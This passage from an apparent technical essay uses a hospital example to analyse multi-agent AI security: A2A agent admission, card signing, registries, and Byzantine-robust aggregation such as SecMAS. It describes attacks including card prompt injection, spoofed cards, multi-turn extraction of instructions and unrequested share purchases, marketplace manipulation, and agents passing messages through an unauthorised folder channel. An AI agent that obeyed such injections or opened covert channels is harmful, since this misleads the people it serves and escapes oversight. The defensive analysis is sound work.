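| A planted note tells the scheduling agent to cancel other patients' slots | Shrinking permissions, since this task covers one patient |
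| A thief copies the agent's token and tries it next week | Expiry |
| A hijacked literature agent contacts the calendar | Separate identities |
| A hijacked orchestrator changes "read" to "cancel" in the clinician's permission | The final check, since her signature no longer matches |
| A hijacked orchestrator books this patient's treatment on a dialysis day | None of the four |
| The literature agent reports a harmful drug as safe, and the draft plan recommends it | None of the four |

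In the dialysis-day case, the clinician asks for one slot for the patient, and the orchestrator arranges one. The right agent books it with a valid token and genuine signatures. The calendar has no basis for rejecting it, because the permission covers booking a slot but not the fact about the patient that makes this booking harmful.

The hospital could narrow the permission to exclude the patient's dialysis days. That would prevent this mistake only if someone foresaw it and kept the list of days up to date. If the dialysis moved to another day, an outdated list would block a safe booking on the old day and allow a dangerous one on the new day. No permission of this kind would catch the harmful drug, because the literature agent is allowed to write summaries and has written one.

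Trust labels could catch some of these cases by preventing web pages from influencing bookings, but they would also block many honest bookings. Restricting permissions has the same drawback as a defence against the attacks of Triedman and colleagues. A team that only has to read a file doesn't need permission to run code, and without that permission the attack on the user's computer fails. But a team that has to write and test a program needs that permission, and if it is hijacked, it can run the attacker's program instead.

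## Admitting external agents

The hospital can limit its own agents because it runs them, but it doesn't run the genetics laboratory's agent. Before the orchestrator sends that agent a task, the hospital has to verify the agent's identity and decide how far to rely on it.

### One protocol for agents and another for tools

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for this kind of contact. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

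MCP connects an agent to a tool, whereas A2A connects it to another agent, which decides how to carry out the task. The laboratory's agent might use MCP to query a database of gene variants while it works on an A2A task from the hospital. The orchestrator would see the task's progress and result, but none of the queries.

A2A is designed to treat agents as opaque to each other, so neither party needs access to the other's memory, tools or plans. The laboratory can keep its methods private and the hospital can do the same with its records, but the hospital then has little more than the results and self-description of the laboratory's agent to judge it by.

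It is unclear how widely organisations use A2A. Ghumare reports that more than 150 support it, whereas Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. Both figures could be right, because a company can endorse a standard without using it.

### From discovery to revocation

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* marks most of its rules as required, recommended or optional. In the hospital's case, the orchestrator is the client because it sends the task, and the laboratory's agent is the server.

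| Step | Required | Recommended or optional | Left to the two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The laboratory makes an agent card available | The hospital may use a fixed address on the laboratory's website, a catalogue or its own settings | Which catalogue to trust |
| Reading the card | The card lists capabilities and skills | The laboratory may keep a fuller card for authenticated clients | What a skill's description means |
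| Checking the signature | A client that checks follows a fixed procedure and rejects expired or revoked keys | Signing is optional, checking is recommended | Which keys to trust |
| Authentication | The connection is encrypted, and the laboratory authenticates every request | The hospital should check the laboratory's certificate | How the hospital obtains its credentials |
| Limited task | The laboratory checks authorisation on every request | It may take skills, actions and data policies into account | Who may do what |
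| Results | Each client can see only the tasks it has a right to see | The hospital should check that a notification belongs to one of its tasks | Whether the result is correct |
| Revocation | Nobody may verify a card with a revoked key | Agents should have a way to revoke credentials | When to end the relationship |

The agent card is a published description of an agent's identity, skills and address. The hospital already has a contract with the laboratory, so hospital staff can enter the card's address by hand. That is safer than searching a catalogue, where another company could present itself as the better laboratory. A hospital that needs a rare test and knows no laboratory offering it would have to search, and A2A has no standard catalogue.

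Each skill on the card has an identifier, a name, a description and keywords, with optional examples. The laboratory might describe one skill as "Reports gene variants that affect the choice of cancer drug". The protocol doesn't define which genes that covers or how accurate the report has to be, so a model or the hospital's own rules must match the task to the skill.

The card can also contain a prompt injection, which is a risk if a model reads it. The hospital should label the card's text as untrusted or, better, keep it away from the orchestrator. An ordinary program can read the address and login requirements, and a staff member can write the description that the orchestrator sees.

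Competitors and attackers can also use a public card to learn what an agent can do. One answer is to include some details only in the fuller card for authenticated clients. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed a way to disclose only selected parts of an agent's description, but a newer draft has since replaced it.

#### How the signature works

A digital signature lets the hospital detect whether anyone has altered the card. The laboratory signs the card with a private key that only it has, and the hospital checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have.

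1. The laboratory takes its card without any signatures or default values and puts it into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. Otherwise a harmless change in spacing would invalidate the signature.
2. It signs this text with its private key. It attaches the signature and a header, which names the key and may give an address for the public key.
3. The hospital receives the card, removes the signature, puts the rest into the same standard form and checks the signature with the public key.

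Let $c$ be the card in standard form, $h$ the header, $b$ a text encoding, $\sigma$ the signature and $pk$ the public key. The card passes if

$$\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}\big(b(h)\,\|\,\text{“.”}\,\|\,b(c),\; \sigma\big) = \text{true},$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text. If anyone changes a letter of the card or the header, the check fails.

The result is only as reliable as the source of $pk$. An impostor can write a card in the laboratory's name, sign it with his own private key, and put the address of his own public key in the header. If the hospital fetches the key from that address, the check succeeds. The hospital should therefore use a key it received by another route, for example when it signed the contract. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but does not require it.

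Because signing is optional, an attacker who alters a signed card can delete the signature. A client that checks signatures only when they are present would accept the altered card. To prevent this, the hospital has to record that this laboratory signs its cards and reject any unsigned card from it. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes signing and checking as separate options that developers have to switch on. A laboratory could therefore sign its cards without any client checking the signatures.

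#### Authentication and the task

The specification requires the laboratory to authenticate every request it receives, but only recommends that the hospital check the laboratory's certificate. A web browser makes the same check to confirm that it has reached the right site. The hospital should treat the check as mandatory, because an impostor posing as the laboratory could collect data and return invented results.

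The orchestrator then asks for the variants in named genes in one sample, giving the sample's number but not the patient's name. The laboratory must check that the hospital is allowed to make this request, but it chooses the rules. It could let each hospital order tests and read results only for its own samples. Ghumare adds that knowing a task's number should not be enough to open the task. Error messages also shouldn't reveal whether a task exists, or a stranger could find valid numbers by trial and error.

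These checks protect the hospital from the laboratory's other customers but don't limit what the laboratory itself does with the sample, so the contract has to set those limits.

The laboratory may also not know which person is behind a request. Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three of their assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. They found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer, though they would still choose A2A again. This is one company's experience, but the missing identity matters to a hospital because the laboratory's log would record the orchestrator and not the clinician.

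The problem grows if the laboratory's agent starts another agent to do part of the work. According to *A2A Trust* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in September, no current standard defines how a database could verify that someone legitimately started the second agent, or that its permissions have not grown. The draft proposes certificates for agents, similar to those for websites, but does not commit the Task Force to anything.

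#### Results and interruptions

A genetic test takes days, so A2A keeps track of the task's state. The laboratory's agent can mark a task as submitted, working, completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause the task when it needs more information or authorisation.

If the laboratory wants to test another gene and needs the patient's consent, its agent marks the task as waiting for authorisation, and the orchestrator passes the request to the clinician. The waiting status doesn't authorise anything, and the clinician's permission for one request should not cover later ones. Any credential should reach the laboratory's agent through a separate secure channel, because otherwise every agent that relays it could read it.

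When the test result is ready, the laboratory can send a notification to an address the hospital has supplied. The notification must include the credentials the hospital gave the laboratory for this purpose, and the hospital must check them. Otherwise, anyone who learned the address could send a false result. The laboratory's agent should refuse to contact private network addresses, since a malicious client could use the notification feature for the request forgery described in the previous section.

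The signature on the card does not cover the test report. The hospital and the laboratory should agree on a form that states the sample number, the method and the person responsible, so the clinician can trace the result.

#### Ending the relationship

If attackers break into the laboratory, the hospital has to undo the admission. It would:

- remove the laboratory's key from its trusted store and delete its saved copy of the card, which it might otherwise use until the copy expires
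- ask the laboratory's agent to cancel open tasks, which may not succeed
- withdraw the credentials for notifications and stop its own requests
- mark recent results as untrusted and tell the clinicians who relied on them.

None of this retrieves data that the laboratory already has. The hospital also has to learn of any break-in, so the contract should require the laboratory to report it promptly.

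### Four claims that need different evidence

After these steps the laboratory's agent may look trustworthy in general, but the hospital has checked only some of what it needs to know.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The card is authentic | A valid signature, checked with a key from a trusted source | Someone has stolen the key |
| The operator is known | A contract or certificate that ties the key to a real organisation | An attacker has hijacked the operator's agent |
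| The agent is competent | Correct results on samples with known answers, accreditation, past performance | The laboratory changes the model after the test |
| The agent will act in the hospital's interest | Shared incentives, penalties, audits, second opinions | It behaves well only while someone is checking |

A valid signature is evidence that the card is authentic. It helps identify the operator only if separate evidence links the key to an organisation. The hospital cannot infer the operator's competence or intentions from the signature, because a fraudulent laboratory can also sign its own card.

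Discussions of trust between agents often group these claims together. Zhu and colleagues put an agent's identity, ownership, role and declared capabilities under one heading, as things to verify before an interaction. That is reasonable for a survey, but a hospital needs to treat identity and competence separately, because it can check an agent's identity before the first contact but has to keep measuring its competence.

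One way is to send the laboratory samples whose correct results the hospital already knows. If the laboratory gets a share $p$ of samples wrong and its errors are independent, it passes $n$ such tests without a mistake with probability

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-p)^n.$$

A laboratory with an error rate of 5% would pass 20 tests in a row about 36% of the time. The hospital would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The laboratory must also be unable to distinguish the test samples from real ones, or it could take special care with them. A month after an agent passes, the same card may lead to a new model, so the hospital would have to repeat the tests. The method also works for other tasks whose answers someone can check, but it hardly works for open-ended advice.

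Even a perfect score would not show that the laboratory acts in the hospital's interest. The laboratory earns money from further tests, and its agent could recommend unnecessary ones while reporting every result correctly. The hospital could compare how often different laboratories recommend further tests, or let the clinician decide whether to order each one.

The insurer is a known organisation and its agent may be highly competent, but the insurer saves money whenever it refuses a claim. The hospital therefore has no reason to expect the agent to favour the patient. It can only hold the insurer to the terms of the policy, with written reasons for decisions and a human reviewer for disputes.

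### False skills and long conversations

An orchestrator that chooses partners by reading their cards can pick the one with the most attractive description, even if it is false. A dishonest operator could claim to offer every genetic test within an hour, and so receive tasks that it can't perform or wants only for the data they contain.

Research on tools suggests that attackers could use malicious agent cards to get their agents selected. Zhu and colleagues describe ToolHijacker, an attack in which researchers added malicious tool descriptions to a library and got agents to select the attacker's tools for particular tasks. Agents are also selected using free-text descriptions, which appear in their cards, but the results for tools don't show how often the attack would succeed with cards.

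In a related attack, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker instead. Ghumare credits the security company Palo Alto Networks with describing this attack. A client can reject the altered copy if it requires cards to be signed and has the right key to check the signature. Signatures don't prevent false claims about skills, because an operator who makes a false claim can also sign the card that contains it.

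The second documented weakness appears after admission. An A2A task can involve many messages over several days, and a malicious agent can behave well in the early ones. The laboratory's agent might first deliver a correct partial result. It could then ask which drugs the clinician is considering, and later which other conditions the patient has, and each question would look like a normal part of the work.

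Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this kind of attack on A2A in 2025. Their malicious research agent used follow-up questions to extract another agent's instructions and conversation history. In a second test, it got a financial assistant to buy shares the user had not asked for. The researchers had built both agents themselves, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how common or reliable it is.

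The protocol helps somewhat, because a completed task accepts no further messages, but an optional identifier can link a new task to an earlier conversation. The hospital could use a new identifier for each test, limit the number of questions per task, and send anything outside an agreed list to the clinician. The filters described earlier would limit what the orchestrator could disclose in any one answer.

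### An experiment with agents that want to sell

An external agent can do harm without breaking any rule of the protocol. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studied this in a simulated market, where 100 customer agents shopped for restaurant meals or home repairs among 300 business agents. Each customer agent knew what its customer needed. It could search for businesses, exchange messages with them and receive offers before choosing one and paying. The main measure was the value of the purchases to the customers minus the prices they paid.

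Some businesses then tried to manipulate the customers' agents. They invented awards and certificates, claimed thousands of satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at competing restaurants. Others used mild prompt injections or aggressive ones that included false emergencies.

Resistance to manipulation differed greatly between models. None of the manipulations changed the choices of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but partly gave way to the aggressive prompt injection. Under prompt injection, agents on GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all payments to the manipulative business. Agents on the two small models also paid it more when it only claimed false credentials or popularity.

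The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. This weakness involved no deception and affected the models more evenly. When given longer lists of search results, agents still contacted few businesses, and customers often did worse.

This result may be the more useful to the hospital, because honest businesses could exploit the bias by answering quickly. If the orchestrator requests quotes from several laboratories, a program could hold all the offers until a deadline and then present them in random order. Choosing a more resistant model would not be enough, because even models that ignored false claims could prefer the first offer.

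The businesses and customers in this market were synthetic, and a business that cheated had no reputation to lose. Sellers in real markets might face more punishment for manipulation, but they would also have time to refine it. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Newer models also varied widely in how well they resisted the privacy attacks in WeClawArena, which suggests that the differences between models have persisted. That benchmark tests different attacks, so it can't show whether newer models still favour early offers. But the variation suggests that the hospital should test its own model against manipulative counterparts before letting it choose between suppliers.

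### Who runs the registry

The hospital can manage a few partners with a list of addresses and keys. If thousands of organisations want to work with agents they have never met, somebody has to keep a registry of agents or provide a substitute. The proposals differ in whom everyone must trust.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) uses a central organisation called the Provider. Users register their agents there, together with rules about who may contact them. A first contact between the hospital and the laboratory would go as follows:

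1. The orchestrator asks the Provider for the laboratory's agent.
2. The Provider checks the laboratory's rules. If they allow the contact, it supplies the agent's details and a key that works once.
3. The two agents use this key to set up a shared secret, and the laboratory's agent issues an access token.
4. The orchestrator uses the token to contact the laboratory's agent directly, until the token expires or reaches its limit of requests.

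The laboratory can block new contacts by changing its rules at the Provider, but tokens it has already issued keep working until they reach their limits. Shorter limits make revocation faster but require agents to contact the Provider more often. In the researchers' tests, the added delay was small and the agents completed their tasks as well as before.

The design assumes that the hospital and the laboratory accept the same Provider and that the Provider applies their rules honestly. The Provider also learns which agents contact each other and when. For a hospital, frequent contact with a laboratory that specialises in one disease could itself be sensitive information.

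*AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agent Exchange Protocol, which has no central registry. Agents tell their neighbours about other agents they know of, giving a short description of each agent, a possible route to it and a pointer to evidence. This information then spreads through the network. An agent treats these entries as unverified until it has the evidence. It then sends a signed test message to confirm that it can reach the other agent, without revealing the task.

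The evidence comes from a shared record in which agents sign entries about what they did and how they rate one another. If an agent signs two conflicting entries for the same position in the record, the others can prove it and exclude that agent. When an agent needs a partner, it first rules out agents that are excluded, unreachable or not trusted enough, then ranks the rest by how well they fit the task.

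AEP still requires members to trust its validators. The network periodically replaces old evidence with a summary signed by a quorum of validators, and new members rely on that summary. Anyone who controls enough validators could therefore control what new members believe about the past. A signed rating proves who gave it, but not that the agent deserved it. A group of dishonest agents could give one another high ratings, and an honest new laboratory would start without any.

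Wang and colleagues report that AEP had the highest task scores of the systems they compared, no privacy leaks and almost no successful injections. When 40% of the agents were malicious, task scores fell by only 3.5%. These results are impressive, but they come from the designers' own experiments and don't show how well AEP would withstand attackers who have studied it. The designers also gave AEP full marks in every category when they compared it with three other protocols.

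Zhu and colleagues discuss using blockchains, another form of shared record, for the same purpose. They say such a record can preserve identities, permissions and past events in a form that many organisations can check, but caution that it can't establish whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information is true.

The payment companies Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working on common rules for identifying agents, according to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. Each agent would be traceable to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. The companies would share certification requirements and monitor agents continuously, but each network would still make its own decision about each agent.

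| Proposal | Who runs the registry | What users have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | One central Provider | It applies the rules honestly and protects what it learns |
| AEP | The agents themselves, with validators for the summaries | Most validators are honest, and ratings mean something |
| Payment networks | Each company, under common rules | The companies check operators carefully and respect one another's checks |

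NIST has not settled the question. Besides its request for information on agent security, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper in February 2026 on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre invited comments on how organisations could apply existing standards, such as those behind web logins, to agents, and proposed a project to demonstrate this. The paper imposes no requirements. The proposed approach would build on the identity systems organisations already run, so it depends on each organisation being able to vouch for its own agents and on others accepting its word.

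Existing security guidance may not fill the gap. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request, scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats, including threats to identity. It concluded that no framework covered most of the threats in any category. Generative AI produced the first list of threats, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

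A central registry is attractive to the hospital if the organisation running it already has a reason to know the laboratories. A body that accredits genetics laboratories inspects them and can withdraw its approval. It could publish each laboratory's public key next to its accreditation, which would tie the key to a real organisation and add some evidence of competence. The laboratory would still have an interest in selling more tests, and the hospital would have to deal with that through its contract and the clinician's judgement.

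## Combining answers when some agents are malicious

An external agent can pass every admission check and still give a false answer. Suppose the hospital's orchestrator asks an outside drug-information agent whether a patient with failing kidneys can take the usual dose of a cancer drug. The agent's card is authentic, its operator is known, and it replies on time in the agreed format. But it recommends the usual dose, which would harm the patient.

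The hospital could ask several agents the same question and combine their answers using the delegation loop's aggregation rule. The choice of rule determines how much harm one lying agent can do.

### Rules that a liar can sway

The simplest rule is to have the orchestrator's model summarise all the answers. Because the model reads every answer, a malicious agent can try to influence it with a planted instruction or plausible reasoning. A prompt injection detector may remove the instruction, but not a false claim such as "the full dose is safe".

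Another rule picks the answer with the highest confidence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) proposes either asking the agent for its confidence or estimating it from the model's internal state. A malicious agent can report 100% confidence. Its internal state is harder to fake, but an outside company is unlikely to give the hospital access to it.

The orchestrator could also have other models grade the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) proposes DecentLLMs, a system in which several judges grade each answer. Combining their grades with a type of median limits the influence of one bad judge, but it doesn't help if most of the judges give a convincing false answer high grades. The same paper describes earlier systems that give more weight to agents with a good reputation. An agent could earn that reputation by answering easy questions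 correctly, then use it to get a false answer accepted on an important question.

### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists studied unreliable participants long before language models. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, but the loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Engineers now call a participant Byzantine if it may do anything, including telling different parties different things.

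Three generals can't be sure of reaching agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant claims that the commander told him to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the commander or the other lieutenant is lying. Reaching agreement despite $t$ traitors takes at least $3t+1$ generals. If the generals can sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, they can reach agreement with any number of traitors.

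The hospital's problem is easier in one respect, because the orchestrator receives every answer itself and the agents don't have to agree on who said what. But a signed answer can still be false. Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote to avoid bad plans. They argue that a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost equally divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad. In medicine, however, if honest agents are almost equally divided over a dose, one side is wrong, and a few liars can make that side win.

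Voting, like any other rule that looks only at the answers, also needs an honest majority. Suppose five agents call the dose safe, five call it unsafe, and one of these groups is lying. The orchestrator sees the same ten answers whichever group is lying, so any fixed rule will choose wrongly in one of the two cases. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) accordingly gives $f < n/2$ as the best achievable limit for $f$ malicious participants among $n$.

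Answers written in ordinary language are also harder to combine. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that classical methods assume deterministic, verifiable behaviour. They assume this only of honest participants, but even honest language models don't behave that way. Two of them can word the same finding differently, so a program can't just count identical answers.

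### SecMAS step by step

Machine learning offers a way to compare answers that are similar but not identical. When many computers train a model together, each proposes a change to it as a list of numbers. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging the proposals, or combining them in any other fixed weighted sum, can't withstand even one malicious computer. An attacker who wants the average of all $n$ proposals to be $v$ can send $nv - S$, where $S$ is the sum of the honest proposals. Their rule, Krum, instead selects one proposal that lies close to many others.

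SecMAS applies this idea to text. Wang and colleagues, who also formalised the delegation loop, designed it for a group of $m$ agents that answer the same question, of which at most $f$ are malicious:

1. An embedding model turns each answer $r_k$ into a list of numbers $e_k$ that represents its meaning.
2. A program calculates the cosine similarity $s_{kl} = \cos(e_k, e_l)$ for every pair. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
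3. For each answer, the program finds the $m-f-2$ most similar other answers, $N_k$, and adds up the similarities:

$$S(r_k) = \sum_{l \in N_k} s_{kl}.$$

4. The orchestrator uses the answer with the highest score.

In an invented example with five agents, one of them malicious, each answer's score is the sum of its similarities to the $5-1-2=2$ closest answers.

| Agent | Answer | Two highest similarities | Score |
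|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halve the dose | 0.90, 0.86 | 1.76 |
| B | Give half the usual dose | 0.90, 0.88 | 1.78 |
| C | Reduce the dose by 50% | 0.88, 0.86 | 1.74 |
| D | Halve the dose, and stop if potassium rises | 0.82, 0.80 | 1.62 |
| E | The full dose is safe | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.95 |

SecMAS selects B's answer. It rejects E's lie, but it also discards D's warning about potassium, because the rule keeps only one answer.

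Counting only the $m-f-2$ most similar answers protects an honest answer from malicious agents that try to lower its score. This leaves out $f+1$ of the other answers. At most $f$ of those can be malicious, so at least one is honest, and every answer that counts towards the score is at least as similar to the answer being scored as that honest one.

### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested SecMAS on 500 tasks, 100 each from education, finance, healthcare, law and news. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and solutions, and Claude Opus 5 checked the solutions. Each system had an orchestrator and four groups of ten agents, with a random mix of six models. In each task, two agents in one group were malicious, and SecMAS was configured for that number. The attack optimised their false answers against a stand-in for the real system.

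The comparison covered five other rules. In one series, the attacker could see the honest answers and knew the orchestrator's model, but had prepared for a rule other than the one in use. The ranges below cover the rules he could have prepared for.

| Rule | Attacks that led to a wrong final answer |
|---|---|
| Summary of all answers | 66–92% |
| Confidence reported by the agent | 43–94% |
| Confidence estimated by a trained model | 53–83% |
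| Grades from several judges (DecentLLMs) | 49–56% |
| Injection detector, then summary | 59–82% |
| SecMAS | 0% |

When the attacker also knew the rule, the attack success rate against the existing rules reached 100%, though it was 90% for DecentLLMs in healthcare. Against SecMAS, it was at most 2% in any domain. Without an attack, SecMAS gave answers about as close to the correct ones as the other rules did. It also resisted attacks well when three of the ten agents were malicious, but it became vulnerable when Wang and colleagues set it to expect one malicious agent and there were two.

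The false answers in the test were probably easier to reject than some real ones would be. Some attacks aimed at a particular false answer, which differed substantially from the correct one. In the others, any serious error counted as a success, but the optimisation favoured large deviations. A real attacker might change only the number in a dose or remove the word "not", which could reverse the meaning but barely change the embedding. The results therefore provide little evidence about small lies, which may be the most dangerous kind in a hospital.

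### What the guarantee requires

SecMAS also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which in principle covers attacks that nobody has tried. It assumes that honest answers are close to the correct one. If $e^*$ is the embedding of the correct answer, each honest answer must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\cos(e_k, e^*) > 1-\epsilon\big) > 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. A small $\sigma$ means that honest answers rarely stray far. The selected answer $e$ then satisfies

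$$\cos(e, e^*) > 1 - C^2\epsilon, \qquad C = 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{m-f-2}{m-2f-1}},$$

with a probability greater than $1 - m\exp(-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2)$.

The proof shows that a malicious answer can still win, but only if it closely resembles an honest one. With ten agents, two of them malicious, a malicious answer has six neighbours. At least five of these are honest, because at most one can come from the other malicious agent. To match an honest answer's score, the malicious answer has to be very similar to at least one of its honest neighbours. That neighbour is close to the correct answer, so the malicious answer can't be far from it either.

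For $m=10$ and $f=2$,

$$C = 1 + 2\sqrt{6/5} \approx 3.19, \qquad C^2 \approx 10.2.$$

Suppose the hospital wants a similarity above 0.9 with 95% confidence. The first requirement means that $10.2\,\epsilon$ can be at most 0.1, so $\epsilon$ must be below about 0.0098. The second means that $10\exp(-\epsilon^2/2\sigma^2)$ can be at most 0.05, which gives

$$\sigma \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln 200}} \approx 0.003.$$

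Honest answers would almost always need a similarity above 0.99 to the correct one. Without an attack, the final answers in the test scored about 0.89 on the scale $(1+\cos)/2$, a cosine of only 0.78. With $\epsilon = 0.22$, the theorem guarantees a similarity above about $-1.24$, which is no guarantee because a cosine can't be lower than $-1$. The comparison is rough, since the theorem is about subtask answers and the 0.78 is for final answers. Even so, the subtask answers would have to be far more uniform than the final ones for the guarantee to be useful.

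SecMAS can work well without meeting these conditions. In the example with five agents, the honest answers were far less than 0.99 similar, but the false one was much further from them than they were from each other. This probably explains the test results too. Those results are good evidence that SecMAS withstands the attacks Wang and colleagues tried, but the proof doesn't guarantee protection against cleverer ones. Wang and colleagues expect that stronger attacks might succeed where the quality of honest answers varies a lot.

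They suggest setting $f$ to $m/2-1$ if the number of malicious agents is unknown. In their test, this hardly affected answer quality. For ten agents, though, it raises $C^2$ to 25, so the guarantee requires even closer agreement among honest agents.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) shows why an honest majority isn't enough when honest participants differ. In one example, three honest computers propose changing a number by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, an average of 0.1. Two malicious ones propose −4 and −2. Taking the median of all five gives −0.1, so the number moves in the wrong direction. The paper also gives conditions under which Krum fails, which depend on how much the honest proposals vary.

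### When there is only one expert

SecMAS needs several agents that can answer the same question. When Wang and colleagues put only one agent in each group, every attack succeeded, because there was nothing to compare the false answer with. Most of the hospital's team has the same problem. The hospital has one records agent and one scheduling agent, and it buys genetic tests from one laboratory.

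The test avoided this problem because each task contained all the information needed to solve it, so any competent agent in the group could find the answer. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that in a team of real specialists, an honest agent can be an outlier because it saw information the others lacked. If the orchestrator asked its whole team about the patient's kidneys, SecMAS might reject the records agent, the only one that had opened the file.

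The hospital could add more records agents, but the guarantee requires at least four answers to tolerate one malicious agent, and all four agents would have access to every patient's file. Comparing their answers might expose an agent that an attacker had hijacked, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong kidney value in the file, because all four would read the same value. If they ran on the same model, they would also share its weaknesses, and a single planted text could leave them without an honest majority.

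Counting agents can also overstate the number of independent opinions. One company could run six of ten outside agents under different names, or all ten could pass on the same laboratory's result. The hospital should therefore count separate owners, models and sources. In Wang and colleagues' test, attacks became less successful as the number of different models increased, which supports mixing models.

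Redundancy suits the literature agent best, because running several without patient data adds little privacy risk.

### When honest agents share a mistake

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models on questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement is easy to explain, as with two Llama models that gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. But a Google model and a Writer model, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of their shared errors. More accurate models also tended to agree more, so choosing the best models doesn't solve the problem.

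*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can weaken voting. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer did not always win the vote.

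An attacker is also more likely to succeed when honest agents make the same mistakes. Suppose two of ten agents are malicious and the other eight are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. The malicious agents get a wrong majority if at least four honest agents are wrong at the same time. If the errors are independent, this happens on about 0.5% of questions. If the eight always make the same mistakes, it happens on 10%, and on those questions the honest agents would produce a wrong majority without the attacker.

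*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts both malicious agents and honest but unreliable ones as Byzantine. In its method, each agent repeatedly grades the answers it receives, discards the worst ones and revises its own. This gives honest agents a chance to correct themselves, and no agent has to trust a malicious agent's stated confidence. But if the agents doing the grading share a misconception, they may discard the correct answer.

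### When the lone dissenter is right

Suppose nine literature agents recommend a drug and the tenth reports that a regulator withdrew it yesterday. SecMAS, like a majority vote, would drop the warning whether the tenth agent is lying or is the only one that searched the latest notices.

This resembles the compromise that Pappu and colleagues observed, in which teams diluted both their expert's advice and a saboteur's. In the research they cite on human teams, success also depends on whether the members who are right can demonstrate it to the others. The tenth agent should therefore have to show its evidence. A program can look for the regulator's notice directly on the regulator's website, and if the notice exists, the other nine recommendations no longer matter.

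The hospital could choose between routine answers by how many agents agree on each, but check every credible safety warning separately. A malicious agent could then waste the hospital's time with false alarms. Requiring a source for each warning would limit this, and the hospital could stop using an agent that repeatedly cites sources that don't exist.

### Checking the answer itself

Checkable evidence works even with one agent. The records agent can return the kidney value with its date and location in the file, and an ordinary program can confirm that the value is there and belongs to this patient. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources, not from consensus. A real source can still mislead, for example if an agent cites one favourable trial and omits three unfavourable ones. A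 second agent that searches for contrary evidence would help more than nine that repeat the first search.

A program can test some results without knowing how an agent reached them. For example, it can recalculate a dose from the patient's weight and kidney function using the hospital's own protocol, and reject the agent's figure if it is too high. The test is reliable only if the protocol and the values are correct, but the agent can't change the outcome by arguing for its figure. There is no such calculation for the best choice between two drugs with different side effects.

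The hospital can't check the genetic test by recalculating anything from the laboratory's report, but it could send a second sample to another laboratory. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong, and a third test may be needed to settle which. The second laboratory should have a different owner and do its own analysis, since two companies using the same subcontractor would repeat its mistakes. A second test costs money and may delay treatment, so the hospital could reserve it for results that would change the choice of drug.

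## Attacks that spread between agents, and channels nobody authorised

SecMAS can withstand $f$ malicious agents, and the hospital has to choose $f$ before the task starts. That number can become too low during the task if one hijacked agent's answer also hijacks the agents that read it.

### Where a planted instruction can go

The first three rows below describe what could happen if the literature agent opens a web page that contains a planted instruction. The last row does not require one.

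| Case | In the hospital | Where a defence has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Single injection | The literature agent leaves a warning out of one summary | On what the agent reads and returns |
| Injection that the victim passes on | The summary repeats the instruction, and the orchestrator copies it into its next assignments | On messages between agents |
| Poisoned shared memory | The literature agent saves the instruction as a note, which other agents read next week | On what agents save and look up |
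| Unauthorised channel | Two agents leave each other messages in a folder meant for temporary files | On everything the agents share |

An instruction spreads only if each recipient accepts it and repeats it in something another agent will read. The hijacked orchestrators that Triedman and colleagues studied accepted the instruction, which was enough to run the attacker's code without their needing to repeat it.

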